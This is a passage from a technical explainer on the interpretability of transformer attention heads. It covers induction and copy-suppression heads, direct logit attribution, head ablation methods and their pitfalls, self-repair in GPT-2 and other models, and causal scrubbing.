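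*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that attention alone is enough to identify induction heads. It cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which a model's ability to copy fell almost linearly as they removed heads, starting with those that had the lowest copying scores. This suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so a copying score wouldn't cleanly separate induction heads from the rest. That is a good reason not to rely on the copying score alone, but a researcher who ignored it would also count heads that attend to the induction target and lower its logit.

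Olsson and colleagues studied six full-scale models with between 4 and 40 layers. In those with more than 16 layers, which had 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, they found a small number of heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. The paper calls them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and lists them among its unexplained curiosities. They show the attention stripe but do not meet the paper's definition of an induction head.

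A head can get a negative copying score without lowering the attended token's logit. The calculation sets below-average changes to zero, so a head scores −1 whether it lowers that logit or leaves it unchanged and raises others. Telling these cases apart requires a measure that keeps the sign of the logit change. For a head that writes nothing, the ratio is 0/0.

### One stripe, three effects

In the earlier A B C A example, the head at the final A gave 0.98 of its attention to B, and its OV circuit added 3 to the logit of any token the head fully attended to. Suppose the attention pattern stays the same and only the OV circuit changes. Suppose also that without the head, the model gives B a probability of 50%, with the rest on tokens that don't occur in the text.

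| OV circuit | Attention to B | Change in B's logit | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 to the attended token | 0.98 | +2.9 | 95% |
| Writes nothing | 0.98 | 0 | 50% |
| Subtracts 3 from the attended token | 0.98 | −2.9 | 5% |

All three heads have the same attention plot and the same prefix-matching score. Only the first is an induction head.

Direct logit attribution separates them. It calculates how much a head at position i changes the logit of token t because of what it reads at position j:

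A(i, j) × (u_t − ū) · W_O v_j

A(i, j) is the attention weight, v_j is the value vector at position j, and W_O is the head's output matrix. The vector u_t is the unembedding vector for token t, and ū is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting ū removes any change that is equal across all logits, since such a change has no effect on the softmax probabilities. For the three heads in the table, the results for B are positive, zero and negative, respectively.

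*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* applies this method to the same repeated sequences it uses to measure attention, so both scores describe the same behaviour. It also studies ten "opinion heads", which carry a user's stated opinion to the model's answer. None of the ten showed any copying on repeated random tokens, which suggests that they are not ordinary induction heads, although an induction head could also repeat an answer that the user names.

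Elhage and colleagues preferred value-weighted attention patterns, a simpler correction that scales each attention weight by the length of the value vector. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the start of the text, where the value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to B, where it has length 5. The products are 0.09 and 0.5, so B receives 85% of the weighted pattern, compared with 10% of the ordinary one.

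This correction would erase the stripe of the second head in the table if its value vectors were zero. It would leave the first and third heads looking identical, because a length has no sign. It also fails when W_O discards a long value vector, so some researchers use the length of W_O v_j instead. Neither length shows whether the head raises or lowers the correct token's logit.

### Copy suppression

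The best-studied head of the third kind is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the head's main role throughout ordinary text is to lower the probability of tokens that the model is about to repeat.

McDougall and colleagues give the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love", which has already occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers tested each step.

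For the output step, they calculated from the weights how attending to each token in the vocabulary changes all the logits. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. The weights also predicted the head's behaviour on real text, where the same was true in 78% of cases of strong attention.

To test the attention step, they used the residual stream direction that predicts a particular token as the head's query. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest attention score went to that same token. The match was much weaker when they used the current token for the query instead of the predicted one. This suggests that the head isn't simply matching similar tokens, which was a possibility because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding.

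To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this account explains, they removed everything the head writes except what the account predicts. From each attended token, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit, and only if the token was among the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They used KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, to compare the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's direct effect altogether. By this measure, the part they kept preserved 76.9% of the head's effect.

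A head like this would show the induction stripe on repeated random tokens. Induction heads in earlier layers predict B, and L10H7 detects that prediction and attends to the earlier B, which is N − 1 positions back. Its stripe would then depend on those earlier heads. I expect the stripe would fade if they were ablated, although the published tests on random tokens don't include this ablation.

McDougall and colleagues compared heads across several families of models. Heads that suppressed the induction target on repeated random tokens also tended to suppress names in indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads a sentence that mentions John and Mary, then describes Mary giving something away, and stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "John". L10H7 ranked first among all the heads on both measures. It suppresses the right answer in both tests because that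 answer has already appeared in the text. On ordinary text, the same suppression reduces the model's loss.

This makes copy suppression a good candidate explanation for the anti-copying heads that Olsson and colleagues found. The link rests on similar behaviour, since the experiments covered GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models, and not the models in which Olsson and colleagues saw those heads. In GPT-2 medium, the attention test on the weights picked out two of the three heads that most strongly opposed the right name. The effect was weaker in Pythia. (McDougall and colleagues use "anti-induction" for lowering the induction target, whereas Sabry and Belz use it for attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token.)

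Nobody knows for certain why these heads form. One theory in *Copy Suppression* is that early heads copy too readily and later heads learn to correct them. The paper suggested checking whether suppression appears during training alongside copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on the names task throughout training. Early in training, all three models preferred the wrong, repeated name. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

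Early in training, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name. The head that would later suppress the name gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention and had almost no direct effect on the name's logit. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted that head's final weights into the early model, the model gained 35 to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. This order of events fits the theory that suppression corrects excessive copying, at least for names.

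Copy suppression can serve another purpose. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a copy-suppressing head in a small model that sorts lists. This head works in parallel with the copying head, so it can't detect and correct the copying head's output. It slightly increases the model's confidence in the right answer. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing L10H7's direct effect makes the model less cautious.

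### Two wirings behind one stripe

The attention stripe does not show how a head finds the induction target, even when the head copies it. In the circuit that Elhage and colleagues read from the weights, a previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. Olsson and colleagues report evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, which they call "pointer-arithmetic".

In A B C A, this mechanism starts with a duplicate-token head. At position 4, this head attends to the first A and copies the vector for position 1 into the residual stream. The induction head converts this into a query for position 2 and attends to B. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the induction head's query. The token-based circuit uses K-composition, in which a previous-token head changes the keys, but this mechanism doesn't need a previous-token head.

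The mechanism requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has because it adds a position vector to each token embedding. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained don't do this, so the mechanism can't work in them. GPT-2 small also has suitable earlier heads. *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* identifies three heads in its first layer that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. In one of them, attention to these copies decays exponentially with distance.

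These heads show that GPT-2 has the necessary parts, but not that its induction heads use them. Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence in one paragraph and give no measurements. *Induction heads*, an illustrated explanation of both circuits, says the position-based one seems to form less easily.

The token-based and position-based mechanisms both put the stripe N − 1 positions back for every block length N, and both allow the same OV circuit, so varying the block length and measuring copying can't distinguish them. A researcher has to intervene on the earlier heads' outputs. Removing the previous-token head's contribution to the keys should disrupt the token-based circuit and leave the position-based one intact.

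### Effects through later layers

Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct contribution to the logits. Like the copying score, it omits any effect the head has through later heads and MLP layers.

Olsson and colleagues give the scores of three heads in their 40-layer model:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |
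| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The translation head is in layer 7. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to the next word in the current one. The stripe is not straight because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word. On repeated random tokens, the head has a higher prefix-matching score than the literal copying head but a far lower copying score.

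The head's direct effects favour the correct translation overall, but it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right translation, even when it attends to the right word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further, which is plausible because more than 30 layers follow it. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they could not measure how much the indirect effects contribute. A low copying score therefore does not show whether a head matters, particularly in an early layer. L10H7 is easier to assess because it is close to the end of its model, and McDougall and colleagues confirmed that most of its effect on the loss is direct.

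Counting heads that show the stripe can also understate how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* adds a dedicated copying component to a transformer. On 128-token sequences, the resulting models had only 4 heads above the attention cutoff, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied random sequences better.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers debated what attention weights show before anyone had described induction heads. In 2019, many papers presented attention weights as evidence of which words had influenced a model's decision. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on several language tasks in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used fairly simple recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with an attention mechanism added (*Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, 2023).

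Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and found that the two often did not correlate. They then found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost the same. They concluded that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and then changed each weight freely. The trained model might never produce the alternative weights, so we learn little about how it works from the fact that they exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to produce different attention while making similar predictions. They also proposed testing whether attention weights from a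 trained model carry useful information when put into a simpler network.

They also rejected the assumption that an explanation has to be unique. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) quotes their position that attention can be "an explanation, not the explanation". Even if two attention patterns can produce the same prediction, the one the model uses may still be part of how it reached that prediction.

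According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith (2019) removed inputs in order of supposed importance and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. A ranking that combined attention with gradients predicted the change better than one based on attention alone.

By 2026, the usual compromise was to use attention plots to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* defends this position and distinguishes a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which correctly predicts the effects of changing the model. An attention stripe is a highly plausible explanation of copying, but testing whether it is faithful requires removing the head or redirecting its attention and checking how the model's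 prediction changes.

Sceptics can still find examples in newer models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that, in Mistral-7B, commas, articles and line breaks at least 65 tokens back get about a sixth of the attention, excluding the default positions that receive unneeded attention. These distant tokens contribute nothing that the current position uses.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) applies to induction a test close to the one Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted. It trained models with a penalty on prefix-matching attention, so each model had to learn a different pattern with its own parameters. At two penalty strengths that reduced the stripe, the models still learned to continue repeated random sequences. One model read the information from positions next to the usual targets, presumably because earlier layers had moved it there. The stripe is therefore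 not necessary for copying, although an ordinary model that has it may still rely on it.

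## Removing heads from small models and from GPT-2

A head can attend to the right token and raise that token's logit even if the model would perform just as well without the head. To test whether the model needs the head, researchers ablate it by removing its output, then measure how much worse the model performs. The results depend heavily on how they remove the output and how the rest of the model responds.

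### Fifty thousand ablations

Olsson and colleagues removed single heads from small models more than 50,000 times, at many points in each model's training. The models had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. For every ablation, the researchers ran the model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" mainly measures the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. In fully trained models with more than one layer, the loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and a loss of 1 nat means the model gave the right token a probability of about 37%.) In the attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all of this improvement from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

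As a second measure, Olsson and colleagues recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed over the phase change, and then how it changed when they removed a head. Removing an induction head tended to undo the earlier change. This token-level measure is more informative than the overall score, because a head could affect the score without affecting the tokens that the model had just learned to predict.

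Olsson and colleagues list two heads as unexplained exceptions. The first developed late in training in the six-layer attention-only model. It was not an induction head, yet removing it also had an effect like reversing the phase change. The second was an induction head in the six-layer model with MLP layers, and removing it had the opposite effect on the score from removing the other induction heads.

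### Why removing other heads raised the score

Removing most of the other heads appeared to *increase* in-context learning. This follows from using a difference between two losses as the score, and doesn't mean that removing them improved the models.

Suppose the loss is 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, and a researcher removes a head that helps the model complete well-known names. At the 50th token, the model has no substitute for this knowledge, so the loss rises by 0.3. By the 500th token, many of the names have already appeared and an induction head can copy them, so the loss rises by only 0.2. The gap between the two losses has grown from 0.4 to 0.5, even though the model is worse at both positions.

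Olsson and colleagues' general explanation is that some tokens are predictable both from ordinary knowledge and from the context, and in-context learning predicts more of them when ordinary prediction fails. The score can also mislead in the other direction, because a head that helps with all late tokens for reasons unrelated to copying would look important for in-context learning. It is therefore easier to interpret the score alongside the two losses used to calculate it.

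### Two ways of removing a head

When a researcher removes a head, later heads no longer receive its output, which can change where they attend. Olsson and colleagues used two procedures that handle this side effect differently.

In a full ablation, the model runs once with the head's output set to zero. Later layers compute all their queries, keys and values from the altered residual stream, so their attention patterns can change.

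A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

1. They run the intact model, save every attention pattern and discard the logits.
2. They run the model again with the head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

In the second run, removing the head can change the information later heads move but not where they attend, so their attention patterns still reflect the removed head's influence.

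The difference is easy to see in the earlier A B C A example, where the induction head gives B an attention weight of 0.98 and adds 3 to the logit of any token it fully attends to:

| Head removed | Procedure | Induction head's attention to B | Its effect on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.98 | +2.9 |
| Previous-token head | Full | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| Previous-token head | Pattern-preserving | 0.98 | +2.9 |
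| Induction head | Either | 0.98 | 0 |

After a full ablation of the previous-token head, the induction head spreads its attention evenly instead of focusing on its target. It then raises A's logit by 1.5, because A occupies two of the four positions, and B's by only half as much. After a pattern-preserving ablation of the same head, the stripe in the induction head's attention pattern stays where it was and copying continues. This procedure therefore can't test whether the previous-token head affects where the induction head attends, and a near-zero result is almost no evidence either way.

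The 2022 paper uses pattern-preserving ablations for all its main results and reports the full ablations in an appendix. This choice makes sense because, with fixed attention patterns, an attention-only model is linear apart from its final normalisation, so removing a head subtracts exactly the terms that contain it. We can then treat in-context learning as a sum and measure how much each head adds.

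The choice makes no difference for the induction heads themselves in the attention-only models, because these heads form in the last layer and no later attention pattern depends on them.

### Models with MLP layers

Olsson and colleagues were confident that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models. For small models with MLP layers, they considered the ablations conclusive evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggestive evidence that these heads account for most of it.

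In an attention-only model, all in-context learning must come from the attention heads, because the direct path depends only on the current token. MLP layers don't move information between positions, but they can interact in complicated ways with the information the heads have moved.

Removing a head can make it look more or less important than it is. For example, the removal might shift the input to an MLP layer enough to disrupt the layer's neurons, even if the head had no useful role of its own. The head would then look too important. An MLP layer might also draw on two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing them one at a time would make both look dispensable.

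The second problem can arise even without MLP layers. If two heads write similar things, the normalisation before the logits can partly make up for the loss of one of them. Single-head ablations measure only the marginal effect of each head with all the others present.

The experiment also required too much compute to run on the full-scale models. By the paper's estimate, the compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much.

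### Removing the wrong thing

GPT-2 small needs so little compute that anyone can test every head on an ordinary computer. Huang (2026) did this in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* and found that a natural way to write the code doesn't remove a head at all.

Each attention layer in GPT-2 small joins the outputs of its 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one list of 768 numbers. It then multiplies the list by an output matrix to get another 768 numbers, which are added to the residual stream. To remove the first head, a researcher has to zero the first 64 numbers before the multiplication. Zeroing the first 64 numbers afterwards causes no error, because the list has the same length, but by then each number is a mixture of all 12 heads' outputs.

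Suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers 3 and 1, and its output matrix turns these into their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head should leave 1 and −1. Zeroing the layer's first output instead leaves 0 and 2, which neither head would write alone, because the matrix has already mixed the two heads.

Huang found this mistake in an existing implementation and compared its results with those of a correct ablation on all 144 heads. The correlation was 0.057, and the two lists of the five heads that seemed most important had no head in common. Two random lists of five would also have no overlap about 84% of the time, so the faulty method was about as good as chance at finding important heads. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no head in common.

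Published reports of ablations rarely describe the code in enough detail for a reader to rule this out. Huang's code automatically checks that the intervention changes only the chosen head's numbers.

### Floors, ceilings and controls

Huang's copying task uses four common words, each a single token, in the form "w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄. w₁ w₂ w₃". The correct continuation is w₄, and GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these right. On the comparison task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, it got 0.0% right.

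Neither percentage leaves enough room to detect damage. At zero, accuracy can't fall. Near 100%, the model may become much less confident while the right word stays its first choice, so accuracy doesn't change. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 nats for copying, or a probability of about 44%. A drop of 0.4 nats would reduce that to about 29%, and in many cases the right word would still be the most likely.

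Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to find the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage, then measured their effects on the other half. Without this split, the five heads would look important partly by luck, since the largest of 144 noisy measurements are likely to be overestimates. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so luck played little part here.

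On the held-out half, removing one of these heads cost 0.412 nats on average. Huang compared this with two sets of 1,000 random groups of five heads:

| Group | Average loss of log-probability | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | n/a |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the random groups reached 0.412, so the p-value was 0.001 in both comparisons, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. The comparison within layers matters because removing heads from some layers may do more damage, whatever the heads' function.

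The five heads clearly affect copying, but they may affect other tasks too. To test this, Huang subtracted the damage to arithmetic from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 examples, having decided in advance to report the result whatever it was. The difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads were clearly more important for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.001).

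The first GPT-2 result implies that removing a selected head raised the loss on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds of the increase on copying. That looks like general damage, but arithmetic is an awkward comparison because the model already gave the right sums a probability below 0.1%. An increase of 0.27 nats there may not mean the same as an equal increase on a task the model performs well. A second task on which GPT-2 does moderately well would be a better control.

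A weakness of the copying task is that the answer is always four tokens back, directly before the full stop. A head that always attended a fixed distance back, or to whatever precedes a full stop, could help the model without matching any earlier token. Varying the length of the word list would distinguish these strategies from induction.

### Two lists with no head in common

Huang's five heads are L0H0, L0H7 and L0H10 in the first layer, L1H3 in the second and L11H0 in the last.

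Scoring heads by attention produces different lists. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between names, scored the model's heads by their attention on 100 random tokens repeated once. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) identifies L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10 as induction heads by attention score. All five are in the middle of the model, and none is on Huang's list.

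Redundancy could explain why these heads are missing from Huang's results. Huang removed only one head at a time, which left four others doing similar work. When Wang removed all five together, GPT-2 small lost 60.8% of its in-context copying. It lost 94.7% when Wang removed the larger community of closely connected heads that includes them. In the same test, removing induction heads from GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large reduced copying by only 4.7% and 3.6%, so the larger models seem to have much more redundancy.

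This also helps explain the earlier result from *Reading Without a Reader* that removing the single head with the highest attention score did little or no special damage in the GPT-2 family. Removing only one head couldn't show whether the model depends on the group.

General damage could explain why Huang's list contains so many early heads. A first-layer head's output feeds into eleven later layers, so setting it to zero may disrupt many computations at once. Early components tend to rank high. *Beyond Importance* (2026), which tested GPT-2 small on recalling facts, found that the first MLP layer ranked highest with each of three replacement methods. Huang found no effect specific to copying, which fits this explanation, although the comparison within layers shows that the selected heads matter more than other heads in the same layer.

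Some of Huang's heads might be the earlier heads that an induction head needs to find its target. GPT-2 small has three first-layer heads that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, and the position-based form of induction would need such a head. If several induction heads rely on one of these, removing that shared head would do more damage than removing any single induction head. The shared head would also be an important part of the circuit without meeting the definition of an induction head.

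Comparing the two kinds of ablation would help decide between these explanations. If a first-layer head matters because it directs later attention, most of the damage should disappear when a researcher forces the later heads to keep their original attention patterns. If the damage remains, the head matters for some other reason. Huang used only full ablations, so the question is open. The effect of L11H0 can't come from steering induction heads, since no attention layer comes after it.

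### Self-repair

Redundancy is a problem even when a researcher removes the right heads, because other parts of the model may change their output in response. *Interpretability in the Wild* found an early example in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads help produce the correct name in the names task described earlier. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads began to do the same job.

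McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of how much an attention layer matters for recalling a fact. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the correct token's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and the later layers run on the changed input. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer might also break later computations.

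The gap arose because a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues warned that a weak ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

The Chinchilla model compensates for removed parts even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training. An early theory that models learn to compensate because of dropout therefore can't be a general explanation.

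Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair appeared in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models tested, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied widely. Removing the same head could eliminate most of its effect on one token and little on the next, and sometimes the model predicted better without a head that had been contributing to the right answer.

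Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda give the result as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

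Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is only 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.31, instead of −0.5. The two percent rescaling has hidden 38% of the head's direct effect, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the number as a rough indication.

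They traced another part to individual neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the head looks less important than it is. L10H7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small, has much the same effect, because removing an induction head weakens the prediction and L10H7 then suppresses it less.

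### Hidden backups or constant opposition?

Researchers disagree about whether components really respond to damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes dormant backups that take over when the main heads fail. When the three name movers were removed from GPT-2 small on the names task, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight known backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

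Ordinary ablation is poor at finding these backups, because removing one from an intact model does little. Gong and colleagues first remove the main heads, then look for heads whose removal now does more damage. They score each method by the chance that it ranks a backup head above a non-backup head, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary ablation scored 0.60 and the new method scored 0.94. When they first removed unrelated heads whose removal did equal damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model performs.

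Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some components always oppose a signal, and removing the signal simply ends the opposition. They tested this by weakening the signal by degrees, mainly in models that judge whether statements are true. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise suddenly, whereas constant opposition should give a straight line:

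E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later component's contribution to the right answer, and λ is the strength of the signal. At λ = 1 the model is intact, at 0 the signal is absent, and at −1 it is reversed. The slope γ is negative for a component that opposes the signal. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. In GPT-2 small's names circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

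The two accounts can describe the same component. If a component's own term is 2 and its slope is −2, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the signal is gone. Gong and colleagues would describe it as a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues would describe it as a fixed response to a changing input. However, the straight lines are evidence against a sudden switch, at least for the tasks in that study.

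*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of compensation when it removed ten heads that retrieve information from the context, one after another, from Pythia-410M. Backup heads contributed more with successive removals, while copy suppression weakened and had almost vanished by the tenth. Cutting only the direct input from the removed heads to the backup heads did not produce the same response, so the removals must affect the backup heads less directly.

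None of these experiments measured self-repair after removing induction heads specifically. A good test would be to use Gong and colleagues' method to remove Wang's five heads from GPT-2 small and see which other heads become more important for copying. Until someone does this, self-repair is a plausible reason for weak ablation results in large models, but researchers shouldn't assume it whenever an induction head seems to do nothing.

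### What to put in a head's place

A model has no neutral setting for an absent head, so any ablation has to put something there. Three choices are common:

| Method | Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Everything the head writes | The model may never have met this value in training |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many texts | Only differences from the average | The average depends on the choice of texts |
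| Resample ablation | The head's output on another text | The link to the current text | Results vary with the other text |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these methods with a fourth, which replaces the output with the constant that worsens the model's predictions least. For mean ablation, the paper averages the output over 20,000 texts, separately for each position.

Zero ablation can be very misleading when a head writes nearly the same output every time. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that always adds 100 to some part of the residual stream. Later layers may rely on this constant, so setting it to zero could ruin the model's predictions even though the head passes on no information about the text. Mean ablation keeps the constant, so it correctly indicates that the head doesn't use its input.

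Some of the importance of L0H0 and the other early heads in Huang's results might come from a constant of this kind. Huang acknowledges that zero is an unnatural value but didn't try the alternatives. Olsson and colleagues also used zeros, but removing induction heads tended to reverse the changes in loss that came with the phase change, which a missing constant would not easily explain.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that appear when models learn to reason, uses zero ablation, which is harsher than mean ablation. Mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

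Zero ablation also distorts normalisation the most. Rushing and Nanda tested one late head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Zeroing the head made the model scale up the remaining logits on all of these tokens, compared with 98.75% for mean ablation and 90.66% for resampling.

Resampling causes a particular problem for induction heads when the other text also contains a repeated sequence, which continues with X. The head's output there raises the logit of X, so putting it into the current text removes support for B and adds support for a wrong token. In the earlier example, the model gave B a probability of 95% with the head and 50% without it. If X would otherwise have a probability of 1%, resampling reduces B to about 43%. Resampling from a text without repetition avoids this, since an induction head with nothing to match mostly attends to the start of the text. More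 generally, Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero, mean and resample ablations all change the signal by an amount that the researcher hasn't chosen and that varies between texts.

The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components that its method identified as necessary for a prediction, the three replacements agreed to within seven percentage points. When it instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampling. Zeroing the rest of the model also removes whatever opposes the prediction, so the remaining components look more capable than they are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sensibly repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

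Another way to check for general damage is to disturb the model by the same amount without removing the component's function. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in a vision model. One of its controls keeps the size of every number in the change but scrambles the signs. If the scrambled change did as much harm as the real ablation, we could infer little from the harm about what the component had computed. This control would work well for Huang's first-layer heads.

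### The dependence claim

A sound ablation is evidence that a model depends on certain heads for a certain behaviour. The evidence is strongest for the small attention-only models, where ablating induction heads removed most of the benefit of a longer context. For GPT-2 small, Wang's removal of five heads together is better evidence than removing any one head, and it shows that the model depends on them substantially but not completely. Huang's experiment shows that copying depends on five other heads, which may or may not belong to the induction circuit.

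A null result is weaker evidence, since a model may use a head whenever it copies and still be able to copy without it. The result is much more convincing if the researcher removes the whole group of heads and then looks for backups.

Ablating a whole head doesn't show which of its connections matter, even when the effect is large. If copying fails after a researcher removes a previous-token head, the induction head may have lost the information it uses to choose where to attend, or the model may have lost something else that the previous-token head supplied to dozens of later components. To tell these apart, the researcher has to leave the previous-token head in place and cut only its connection to the induction head.

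## Testing the connection between the two heads

Redwood Research tested this connection in two-layer attention-only models, which are small enough to rerun many times with almost any part replaced. In its contribution to the 2022 induction heads paper, Redwood examined the simpler question of how closely each head follows the rule usually used to describe it.

### Replacing attention with an ideal pattern

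In the replication that Olsson and colleagues published, Redwood replaced each head's attention scores with scores that follow an exact rule. Three measurements of the loss show how much of the head's benefit the rule preserves:

share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the ideal pattern) / (loss without the head − loss of the intact model)

If the intact model has a loss of 3.0, ablating a head raises it to 3.4, and using the ideal pattern instead gives 3.1, then the ideal pattern reverses 0.3 of the 0.4 increase, or 75%.

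As described earlier, the rule recovered 99% for the previous-token head but only about 75% for the induction head, even with two-token matches included.

The missing quarter means that the textbook description omits part of what determines where an induction head attends. The gain from two-token matches suggests that one omitted factor is the token before the matched one. A common word such as "the" may have occurred ten times with ten different continuations, so matching it alone doesn't favor any of them, while matching "under the" may leave only one candidate. Olsson and colleagues also often saw heads fuzzily match several preceding tokens, which an exact rule would miss. The gap can't be explained by the somewhat loose copying of Redwood's induction heads, because replacing the attention pattern doesn't change the OV circuit.

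Like a pattern-preserving ablation, this method can't test whether the two heads are connected, because it holds the induction head's attention pattern fixed. The 99% result shows that attending one token back accounts for nearly all of the earlier head's usefulness, but it doesn't show which later components use that head's output. To find out, a researcher has to change the induction head's input.

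### Causal scrubbing

Redwood's more general method is causal scrubbing. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, set it out as follows:

1. They draw the model as a graph whose nodes are computations and whose arrows carry results from one computation to the next.
2. They draw a simpler graph of what the model supposedly computes, and match each of its nodes to a node in the model. Any part of the model without a match is irrelevant according to the hypothesis.
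3. They give every route through the model its own copy of the input, so that they can change one route and leave the others alone.
4. They swap in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this makes no difference.
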